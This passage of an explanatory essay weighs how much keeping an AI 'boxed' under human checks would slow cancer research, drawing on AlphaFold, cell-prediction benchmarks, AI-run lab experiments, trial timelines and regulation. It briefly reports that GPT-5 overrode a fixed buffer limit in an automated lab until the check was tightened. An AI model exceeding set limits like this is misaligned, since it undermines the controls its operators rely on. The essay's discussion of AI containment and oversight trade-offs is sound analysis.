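The AI has a better chance if somebody has already done the decisive experiment without realising it. If a chance mutation has destroyed gene A in a few tumours, the AI can look up whether B is still active in them. This comes close to testing the drug without a new experiment, although those tumours may differ from the rest in other ways too. Scientists have also published the results of many thousands of deliberate interventions, including drug trials and experiments that switch genes off one at a time. So the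 AI's chances depend less on how much data it has than on whether the data include the right comparison. An AI that could search all the records would probably find useful comparisons that people have overlooked.

### What AlphaFold had that cancer lacks

The protein-folding part of the scenario Kelly criticised turned out to be fairly realistic. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape. Proteins are folded chains of amino acids, and their shape largely determines what they do. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years.

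AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large, clean database of protein structures that laboratories around the world had been depositing since 1971. By 2020 it held about 170,000. AlphaFold also used the amino acid sequences of related proteins from many species. When two parts of a protein touch, they tend to evolve together, so these sequences contain clues to the protein's shape.

The required output was also well defined, since a structure is a list of the positions of a protein's atoms. Since 1994, researchers have had a fair way to check predictions through a contest called CASP, which gives entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of around 90 comparable to a laboratory result.

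*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, attributes AlphaFold's strength to narrow, specialised data that people had collected over decades. DeepMind could have done the computing in a sealed room and lost almost nothing, but only because half a century of laboratory work had already supplied the data. AlphaFold's database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures could now go into a boxed AI's library. The structures would help the AI design a molecule that fits a particular protein, but they wouldn't show which protein to block or how blocking it would affect the patient.

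Cancer researchers have plenty of data, but it is far less clean. Hospitals record different things in different ways, lose touch with patients, and often sample a tumour only once, before treatment. The required output isn't well defined either, because a treatment involves choosing drugs, doses, timing and patients, and the best choice for one tumour may be useless for another. Most importantly, nobody has a hidden set of correct answers to check the AI's proposals against. The nearest equivalent to CASP is a clinical trial, which takes years and has to happen outside the box.

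### What a biopsy leaves out

Much of what researchers need to know about a tumour is how it changes. Its cells mutate as they divide, and a drug kills the vulnerable ones and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. A biopsy samples only the part of the tumour that the needle reached, at a single moment in this process.

Suppose a tumour of a billion cells shrinks under treatment, then grows back resistant to the drug. Perhaps one cell in a million, or 1,000 in all, was resistant from the start. If the laboratory examined 10,000 cells from the original biopsy, it had about a 1 per cent chance of finding a resistant one. Or perhaps no cell was resistant at first, and some became resistant in response to the drug. Under either explanation, we would expect to find no resistant cells in the first biopsy and a second one full of them.

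The right treatment may depend on which explanation is true. If resistant cells were there all along, it makes sense to give a second drug at the start, while they are few. If the drug causes the resistance, it may be better to block that change or to interrupt the treatment. No amount of thinking about those two biopsies would show which explanation is true, but a larger sample or an experiment on the patient's cells might.

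A biopsy preserves some of a tumor's history. Cells inherit mutations from their ancestors, so mutations that every cell shares probably arose early. An AI can use this to draw a family tree of the cells, but the tree leaves out lineages that died out and those the needle missed, and it can't show which lineage would survive the next drug.

### Predicting how cells respond

A boxed AI could skip many experiments if it could predict their results. For several years, researchers have been trying to do this for single cells with models sometimes called virtual cells. They train the models on data from experiments in which scientists turn one gene up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They then test whether the models can predict the effect of changing a gene that none of those experiments changed.

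*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, August 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods for predicting the effects of changing one or two genes. Five were foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad collections of data. None of the seven did better than the simple methods. *Systema*, also from August 2025, compared three established models with an even simpler method, which predicts that any change to a single gene will produce the average of all the cells in the data that had a gene changed. Across ten datasets, this method did about as well as the three models.

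Cells respond in similar ways to many disturbances, so a crude average can predict well, and a model can score well with little information about the particular gene. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by separating familiar gene changes from unfamiliar ones. They used four human cell lines, three of which came from cancers, and combined the same prediction component with three foundation models. They scored each prediction by its correlation with the measured change, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

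| Method | Average score on all gene changes held out of training | Average score on changes whose effects were unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average response in the training data | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| An earlier deep-learning model | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Three foundation models | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Simple regression on the same inputs | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.14 to 0.16 |

Every method was close to useless on unfamiliar changes, and each foundation model did worse than the simple regression. For example, the models did badly on SNAPC5 because nothing in the training data had a similar effect. They accurately predicted the effect of turning down RPL6, which helps build ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, because the training data included other ribosome genes with similar effects.

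Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a component that all three models shared. Its first layer adds nearly the same list of numbers to every cell, and the later layers use that list to tell gene changes apart. The useful lists are all combinations of 4 to 32 basic patterns fixed by the training data, so the component predicts poorly when a response requires a different pattern.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to discover new biology, since a new kind of treatment may well have effects unlike anything in the records. But in the same work, predictions tend to be more accurate when the predicted response is closer to one in the training data, so researchers can estimate how far to trust a prediction before they run the experiment. A boxed AI could use this estimate to decide which of its questions need laboratory work.

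Drug researchers often also need the reverse prediction, because they know what change they want in a diseased cell and have to find a gene that would produce it. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which three models built to predict effects did little better than chance at identifying causes. The paper concludes that a model that is good at predicting effects is not necessarily good at identifying causes.

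These results may understate what AI in general can do. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures, and says "the jury is still out". *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that the task remains difficult, especially when the experiments cover the whole genome. But in one dataset, models that represented genes using written descriptions of their functions were particularly good at predicting which genes would respond. An AI that has read the whole biological literature might therefore fill some gaps in the measurements.

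The usual simple method for predicting the effect of changing two genes is to add their separate effects, but *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that this can fail when the genes interact. This weakness matters for drug combinations, because doctors often combine cancer drugs in the hope that they will do more together than separately.

None of these tests involved a superintelligence, so the models may have missed information that was in the data. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this. They averaged the training responses most similar to the correct answer, and the result beat the models' predictions. This method can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the answer, but it means the training data contained better matches than the models found. A more capable AI could probably find more of them, though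 it would still struggle when no good match existed.

### Ideas that people went on to test

Proposing an idea is easier than predicting a cell's whole response, because people can test the best few suggestions and discard the rest. Several AI systems have used existing data to propose biomedical ideas that laboratory experiments later supported.

In February 2025 Google described its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The agents worked from published research and could search the web. Google asked them for existing drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose some of the suggestions to test, and several of the drugs slowed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses that patients could plausibly take. One was binimetinib, which doctors already used against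 melanoma. The result is real but modest, because many substances that harm cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

Three months later, FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a system called Robin. Its agents searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People ran laboratory tests on the drugs Robin suggested. Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan. It needed these new results as well as the literature to arrive at ripasudil. The drug increased debris clearance in cultured cells, but FutureHouse had not tested whether it protected anyone's sight.

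The example closest to curing cancer by studying data came from Google and Yale University in October 2025. Their model, C2S-Scale, was trained on data from more than 50 million cells, each written as a "sentence" of gene names ordered from most to least active. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumours easier for the immune system to recognise, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. They had the model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, and it picked out silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug that nobody had reported using in this way.

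The researchers then tested the prediction on human cells of a type that the model had not seen in training. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on how much the cells displayed fragments of their proteins to the immune system, and a low dose of interferon, an immune signalling protein, had only a modest effect. Together they increased the display by about 50 per cent. Adding up their separate effects would have missed this interaction, so the result counts against the most pessimistic reading of the benchmarks. But one success can't show how often such predictions fail, and the test was on cells in a dish, with no immune system present to attack a tumour.

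All three systems suggested existing drugs. This saves years of work, because chemists know how to make them and doctors have some idea whether they are safe. But the drugs still need trials for the new disease, and one that has worked only in cultured cells is far from being a treatment.

### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen objection

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed a more independent kind of discovery, in which Claude found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

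Anthropic asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the search covered 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the agents gathered more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to around 20. One agent noticed regular repeats beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria and reported them to the scientists. Anthropic named the system ART.

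Anthropic's team first tested the finding by reanalysing data that another group had published in 2022. That group had measured the RNA that one of these viruses produces during an infection, but had not studied ART. Anthropic's team found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli*, which also produced small RNAs. Nobody has shown that the supposed enzyme is active, that it uses those RNAs, or that ART can edit genes. ART's function is unknown, and it has no established connection to cancer.

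Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. The New York Times covered his objection in an article that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to a summary by the Russian news site The Insider, Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 measurements as Anthropic. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

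Mestre told CNN, according to Scripps News, that he could not show Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He said information from his work might have reached the model through training, but he found it more plausible that people had brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see those conversations.

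The evidence does not settle the dispute over whether Claude worked independently. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, users' private work may have influenced a model that its makers say worked alone. Google's co-scientist raised a similar problem. It reproduced an unpublished idea about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria, which a team at Imperial College London had developed over about a decade. But one of the team's earlier papers already contained an important part of the answer.

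Mestre's objection, however, matters more for scientific credit than for the question of what existing data can reveal. If he is right, two groups independently recognised ART's RNAs in the same four-year-old measurements, which confirms that the information was there to find. Neither group has publicly established what ART does, and the data may not contain the answer. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London who works on AI and brain imaging, told CNN that, in his experience, most of the work is turning an interesting pattern into knowledge that people can use.

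Anthropic ran into the same limit with vaults, barrel-shaped protein structures discovered in rat cells in 1986 whose purpose is still unknown. In November, Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Claude to search a database of 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, and had found some in bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. When they put candidate genes into *E. coli*, 15 yielded protein that they could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thought the search result unsurprising, since earlier research had pointed the same way, and considered the laboratory confirmation the real advance. The work has not yet been peer-reviewed, and it does not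 explain what vaults are for.

Keeping Claude offline would have hindered either search very little, provided that its developers had copied in the sequence databases and the 2022 measurements. They would have needed to predict which old datasets might be useful, or let the AI ask for more. An unrestricted AI could also write to a hospital or another laboratory for unpublished records, while a boxed one would have to persuade its operators to do so. But if nobody has measured what ART does, or what happened inside a tumour between two biopsies, neither AI would have that information.

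## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials outside the box

If the research needs a measurement that nobody has made, a boxed AI has to leave it to people, who make it in a laboratory or on a patient. How much this slows the research depends on how long each part of an experiment takes.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a boxed AI suspects that a tumour resists a drug because its cells switch on a particular gene. Testing this might go as follows:

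1. The AI writes a protocol, which names the cells, the doses, the number of repeats and the measurements.
2. People check the protocol for mistakes and hazards. Because the AI is boxed, they also look for a hidden purpose.
3. They order any supplies they lack. If the experiment uses animals or patients' tissue, an ethics committee usually has to approve it.
4. A technician sets up the experiment, which typically takes hours.
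5. Everyone waits for the cells to grow. Many human cancer cells take a day or more to divide, so a test of resistance can take weeks, and tumours in mice can take months.
6. Someone measures the result and copies the data into the box.

Boxing the AI adds only two steps, the search for hidden purposes and the copying. An unrestricted AI would avoid both and might also set up the experiment faster if it controlled robots, but it would still have to wait for the cells.

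### A loop run by people

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an arrangement much like this one. Scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, ran experiments that the language model GPT-5 proposed, then uploaded the results. They gave it no guidance apart from clarifying questions.

GPT-5's task was to improve cloning, the standard way of copying a piece of DNA. Scientists join the piece to a ring of DNA and put the ring into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. A bacterium that takes up a complete ring can grow into a visible colony, so scientists can count the colonies to measure how well the procedure worked.

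GPT-5 had five rounds to improve the joining step. It proposed 8 to 10 reactions in each round, 44 in all, and saw the best results before proposing the next batch. For the second step, getting the rings into the bacteria, it had one round and made 13 suggestions. Together, the best versions of the two steps produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

Most of that gain came from the step without feedback. Over five rounds, GPT-5 made the joining step 2.6 times as efficient by adding two proteins, one that untangles loose ends of DNA and one that helps matching ends find each other. In its one round on the second step, it found an almost trivial change that gave a 36-fold improvement: spin the cells in a centrifuge, remove half the liquid and remix them before adding the DNA. OpenAI points out that its fixed prompts kept the model exploring and gave it little chance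 to refine what it found. Even so, the result is encouraging for a boxed AI, because one good batch of suggestions achieved more than several rounds with feedback.

The scientists measured each reaction only once at first. When they retested the eight best joining reactions, many of the improvements shrank, so some of the feedback GPT-5 had been learning from was noise.

Each round took one or two days, so a laboratory that worked every day of the year could complete roughly 180 to 365 rounds, though a real one would complete fewer. Some of GPT-5's reactions had to wait for a later round because the laboratory didn't have the ingredients, and an unrestricted AI would have had to wait for the same deliveries.

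Red Queen Bio also helped build a robot that follows instructions in plain English, and compared its work with the scientists'. One of GPT-5's early protocols improved on the standard method by a factor of 2.13 when the robot ran it and 2.39 when the scientists did. But the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists, so in this case GPT-5 would have gained little from controlling the robot directly.

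### A loop run by robots

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) announced a much larger experiment at Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. OpenAI argued that progress in much of life science is limited by how many times researchers can run an experiment, learn from the result and try again.

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a tube, using the contents of broken-up bacteria. The recipe has dozens of possible ingredients, and GPT-5 had to find a cheaper recipe for a protein that is easy to measure because it glows green. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe each round in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed recipes for plates of 384 tiny wells. Software checked that each design used available ingredients in permitted amounts, and robots mixed the recipes and generally left them for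 20 hours. The measurements then went back to GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions and prepared and loaded the supplies.

Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested about 29,500 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. The staff deserve some of the credit, because they, not GPT-5, set the standard amounts of cell extract and DNA. They set both lower than in the previous record recipe, where the two accounted for more than 90 per cent of the cost. The improvement may be fairly specific to the green protein. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard laboratory gel.

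Incubation for all six rounds would have taken five days of the six months if the plates in each round had been incubated together. People spent much of the remaining time between rounds reformulating ingredients that were clogging the process, buying new ones that GPT-5 had specified, and improving the DNA and the cell extract. Plates also had to wait for busy machines. The last three rounds took two months, a pace of 18 rounds a year, compared with 9 a year for the first three.

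For the first three rounds, GPT-5 had no internet access and no computer on which to analyse data. The team then gave it both, along with more detailed measurements and the paper describing the previous record, and its results improved sharply. This is about as close as anyone has come to opening a box halfway through an experiment. But the team changed the DNA and the cell extract at the same time, so no one can tell how much the new access helped. GPT-5 had also suggested several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it saw the paper.

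Even in this "autonomous" laboratory, GPT-5 could only fill in a form, and software rejected entries that broke the rules. Developers could give a boxed AI the same limited access to robots. In one design, however, GPT-5 overrode the fixed amount of a buffer solution to make room for other ingredients, and the software allowed this until the team tightened the check.

### The price of keeping people in the loop

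If a round of experiments takes d days and the box adds r days of checking and copying, 365 / (d + r) rounds fit in a year. The table applies this formula to the two OpenAI projects and to a hypothetical 90-day study of tumours in mice.

| Experiment | Days per round | Rounds a year without the box | With one extra day per round | With one extra week per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning at Red Queen Bio (slower pace) | 2 | 183 | 122 | 41 |
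| Ginkgo's last three rounds | 20 | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| Tumours in mice | 90 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

If people take a day to check each request, the cloning project gets through a third fewer rounds, and the mouse study about 1 per cent fewer. The speed of checking therefore matters a lot for short experiments and very little for long ones. Cancer research involves both, but a treatment has to get through the long ones before anyone can use it.

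A boxed AI can make up for some lost rounds of experiments by requesting more experiments in each round. Ginkgo's laboratory ran rounds far less often than Red Queen Bio's could have, but tested about 5,000 recipes in each, compared with Red Queen Bio's nine. This works when the AI can list the possibilities in advance, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as when researchers trace a chain of genes one link at a time.

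Direct control of a laboratory would also help an AI less than it might seem, because robots still can't do much of the work. Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit told Transformer that robots struggle with biology research, where people constantly make small decisions based on faint signals. According to Transformer, machines that can handle wriggling mouse pups will take years, if not decades, to build. As robots improve, a ban on controlling them will hinder research more, especially the short experiments that the box already hinders most.

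With better predictions, an AI would need fewer rounds, which is especially valuable inside a box, where every round takes longer. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports a newer test of this kind of skill, in which models have to link changes in real laboratory protocols to their results. GPT-Rosalind, a model for life scientists, scored 63.2 per cent, and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 55.8 per cent.

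### From a candidate to an approved drug

If the laboratory work produces a candidate drug, the drug then has to go through clinical trials. Phase I tests for a safe dose in a small group of people, who in cancer research are usually patients. Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, such as shrinking tumours. Phase III compares it with existing treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results.

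*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives typical durations for successful drugs of all kinds between 2011 and 2020. The time before trials is less certain. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 5.1 years between a company's first funding and its first trial, but it covered only nine companies, and the time varied greatly between them.

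| Stage | Typical length in years |
|---|---|
| First funding to first trial | 5.1 |
| Phase I | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 |

The last four stages add up to 10.5 years. Cancer trials typically last 30 to 40 per cent longer than others, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, but cancer drugs that succeed seem to get through the whole process faster. *Breast cancer drugs* found that the median time from permission to start human trials to FDA approval was 7.8 years for breast cancer drugs and 6.9 years for other cancer drugs. The most likely explanation is that the FDA approves many cancer drugs early, on preliminary evidence.

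The process isn't getting reliably faster. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) puts the industry average at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) attributes the slow pace to slow patient recruitment, the length of the trials and the gaps between them. IQVIA, which runs trials and sells health data, also found that those gaps had grown by three months. Nobody learns anything about the drug during a gap, so better organisation could shorten the gaps without weakening the evidence.

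About 10 per cent of drugs that enter phase I win approval. For cancer drugs, Business Wire reported that IQVIA estimated the chance of getting through every stage at 4 per cent in 2022 and 10 per cent in 2023, so a single year's figure is not very reliable.

### How much time instant discovery would save

For a drug that succeeds, a simple formula shows how much an AI could help by speeding up discovery:

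total time = discovery time / speed-up + trial time + review time

Using rounded figures from the table, discovery takes 5 years, trials take 9.2 and review takes 1.3.

| Speed-up in discovery | Discovery (years) | Trials and review (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Twice as fast | 2.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| Five times as fast | 1.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.5 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
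| Instant | 0.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Even instant discovery would shorten the total time by less than a third. If the steps after discovery take 6.9 years, the shorter figure for cancer drugs, instant discovery would shorten the total by 42 per cent, from 11.9 years to 6.9. A tenfold speed-up would cut discovery from five years to six months, so an AI a thousand times faster still would get the drug to patients only six months sooner.

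Suppose that an unrestricted AI makes discovery ten times as fast, and that the same AI in a box makes it only five times as fast. The drug arrives after 11 years without the box and 11.5 years with it, a delay of six months. If the box is so strict that discovery is only twice as fast, the delay is two years. Trials and review take 10.5 years with or without the box, so they don't affect the size of the delay. Long trials are therefore a good reason to doubt promises of quick cures, but they are no argument against boxing. If anything, they make a box easier to tolerate, since the delay it adds is a small part of the total.

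The cancellation depends on the two AIs producing equally good drugs. If isolation leads the boxed AI to propose worse ones, more of them will fail in trials, and the box could cause a delay of much more than six months.

### What better candidates would change

If each candidate independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n candidates succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p) / p. The last column of the table assumes that researchers test one candidate at a time and that each failure takes four years.

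| Chance that a candidate succeeds | Candidates needed for a 90% chance of a success | Average failures before the first success | Years spent on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 9 | 36 |
| 30% | 7 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 4 |

When companies can afford to test many candidates at once, a higher success rate mainly saves money and spares patients from useless drugs. But candidates based on the same mistaken theory tend to fail together, and researchers may need to see one fail before they know what to try next. In those cases, raising the success rate from 10 to 50 per cent could save decades, far more than instant discovery would, and a box that lowered the rate from 50 to 30 per cent could add five years.

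Some early evidence suggests that AI helps. IQVIA (2026) compared drug programmes that used AI with similar programmes that didn't, at small biotech companies. In the most recent three years, 75 per cent of the AI programmes succeeded in phase I, a higher rate than for the others. But phase I mostly tests safety, and drugs often fail later because they don't work. Even if AI raised the phase I success rate by half, a 10 per cent chance of approval would rise only to 15 per cent unless the later phases improved too.

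One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, which used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, not cancer. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose slightly in patients on the highest dose and fell slightly in those on a placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

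People disagree about what counts as an AI-designed drug. When a cancer vaccine from Moderna made headlines in August 2026, many people in Silicon Valley presented it as an AI discovery. Transformer called this "a huge stretch", because Moderna had used fairly ordinary machine learning and human trials had begun before ChatGPT came out.

### Could trials take one year?

Amodei's prediction of a tenfold acceleration depends on drugs getting much better. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most progress in biology, and that a few very able researchers make a disproportionate share of them. He thought many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If talent limits such discoveries, millions of capable AIs could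 make them much more often. He accepted that trials take time, but argued that they are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes a large study.

The statistics support him on this point. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual standards require roughly this many deaths before researchers can conclude that a drug extends life:

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln h)²

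Here h is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the old treatment. A trial needs about 630 deaths if the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth (h = 0.8), but only about 65 if the drug halves it (h = 0.5). If a trial enrolled 1,000 patients on the same day and a fifth of those on the old treatment died each year, it would take about five years to reach 630 deaths in the first case, but only about five months to reach 65 in the second.

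In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei went further and speculated that trials of better drugs might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its length. She argues that researchers have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for results however good the drug is.

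Her main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and about 84 per cent of its phase III trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent across all diseases. By Amodei's reasoning, drugs for it should be easy to develop. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage trials, because researchers have to wait for enough patients in each trial to break a bone. A trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

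Teslo's example is weaker evidence about cancer, as she more or less acknowledges. Cancer trials can often use a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for survival. She cites a 2015 study of blood cancers and solid tumours. About 92 per cent of blood cancer approvals relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half of solid tumour approvals. Blood cancers attracted more than twice as much private research money, which the study attributed to their shorter trials.

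The death-rate calculation also shows that a drug's quality affects the speed of its trial more than Teslo suggests. She notes that researchers can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, but doubts that this will happen often enough to solve the problem. Amodei is probably right that a spectacular drug for an aggressive cancer could be shown to work within a year of its first large trial. But five months of data can't show whether patients are still free of cancer after five years, or whether the drug causes harm later. And in slow-growing cancers, few patients die in any one year, so it could take years to show that even an excellent drug works.

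Teslo's other objection is that AI models for drug development need data from early human trials to get much better at predicting which drugs will work. The models learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which are often poor guides to people. Each early trial is therefore another round of the experimental loop, and it takes a year or more. She wants these trials to start sooner, as they do in Australia, where most need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian trials start about twice as fast as American ones.

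An unrestricted AI could help speed up clinical trials by searching hospital records for suitable patients, choosing sites and following up on paperwork. A boxed AI could design the same trials and draft the same documents, but people would have to give it the records and send its letters. Less capable and potentially less dangerous AI systems could do much of this routine work.

### Data, regulation and money

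*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to curing cancer are poor data, outdated regulation and bad incentives, rather than a shortage of intelligence. Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

She argues that hospitals designed their electronic records for billing and that up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI that learns from the literature will also learn its mistakes. She also says that the FDA judges drugs by their average effect, under a framework that dates from 1962. A drug that works remarkably well in 30 per cent of patients can therefore fail its trial and never reach the people it would have cured.

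Javorsky's examples about incentives are the most convincing. AI helped researchers discover halicin, an antibiotic, and they published laboratory evidence for it in 2020. Patients still can't get it, which she attributes to the poor profits from antibiotics. Tanespimycin, a cancer drug, was difficult to make, and its patent had too little time left for further trials to pay off. A more intelligent AI wouldn't have made either drug profitable, except perhaps by finding a cheaper way to make it.

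Her evidence that intelligence doesn't matter is weaker. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while, she says, cancer deaths and drug approvals barely changed. But that estimate mostly measures how much people publish rather than how much they understand. And according to the American Cancer Society, the age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991 because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

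Some of the solutions she proposes also require difficult research. She calls finding reliable surrogate endpoints "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine". She also wants better laboratory models of human disease because, by her figures, 97 per cent of cures in mice fail in people. Capable AI could help with both. In *F Cancer* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, usually a critic of AI companies, agreed with her about incentives but thought she underestimated the need for better algorithms.

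Amodei now agrees that regulation is a serious obstacle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process, and that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some tests. For example, toxicity predictions might replace tests on several animal species, and better dose predictions could allow researchers to test fewer doses in patients. Trials might also need fewer participants if researchers could compare the new drug with a "synthetic" control group based on existing data. Like Teslo and Javorsky, he wants more surrogate endpoints.

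The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School, accepts that the FDA can't review every AI-generated medicine using an old template, but argues that a prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients. It recommends testing whether a model is reliable for each particular decision. This seems sensible, because a model could choose doses very well but predict survival badly.

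Since 1992 the FDA has used a shortcut for some cancer drugs, called accelerated approval. It approves them early, usually on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, and requires the companies to confirm the benefit afterwards. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 such approvals granted up to 2022. By August 2024, 61 per cent had been converted to full approval, 19 per cent had been withdrawn and 20 per cent were still awaiting a decision. The withdrawals typically came nearly four years after approval, and many patients took those drugs in the meantime.

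*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* found that less than a third of the cancer drug approvals the FDA granted between 2006 and 2023 had been shown to extend life. Part of the reason is that researchers tested for a survival benefit in only about half of the approvals based on surrogate endpoints. If an AI found a surrogate that predicted survival, and trials confirmed it, approving drugs based on that surrogate would be much safer.

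Accelerated approval saves about three years of development, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. In the earlier example, releasing the AI from its box saved six months.

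## Restrictions on biological knowledge and answers

That six-month estimate assumes that a boxed AI proposes drugs as good as an unrestricted AI's. The assumption is weakest when developers limit what the AI knows about biology or what it may say. Several companies already do this with their public models because they fear people could use them to make biological weapons.

| Restriction | How it works | Can developers lift it for chosen users? |
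|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Developers remove documents on dangerous topics before they train the model | Only by training another model or supplying the missing documents |
| Refusal training | Developers train the model to decline certain requests | Partly, with further training or different instructions |
| Classifiers | Smaller AI systems check questions and answers, and block some of them | Yes, by switching them off or adjusting them |

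Lifting restrictions for people whose identity and work the developer has checked is called vetted or trusted access.

### Medicine that resembles weapons research

The restrictions target dual-use knowledge, which can be used for both medicine and weapons. Several kinds of cancer research depend on it. Gene therapies often use a modified virus, called a viral vector, to carry a gene into a patient's cells. Oncolytic viruses infect and kill cancer cells, and doctors have used one against melanoma for about a decade. Some drugs for blood cancers carry part of a bacterial toxin into the diseased cells. Researchers also need to understand the viruses that cause cancer, such as the papillomaviruses behind most cervical cancers.

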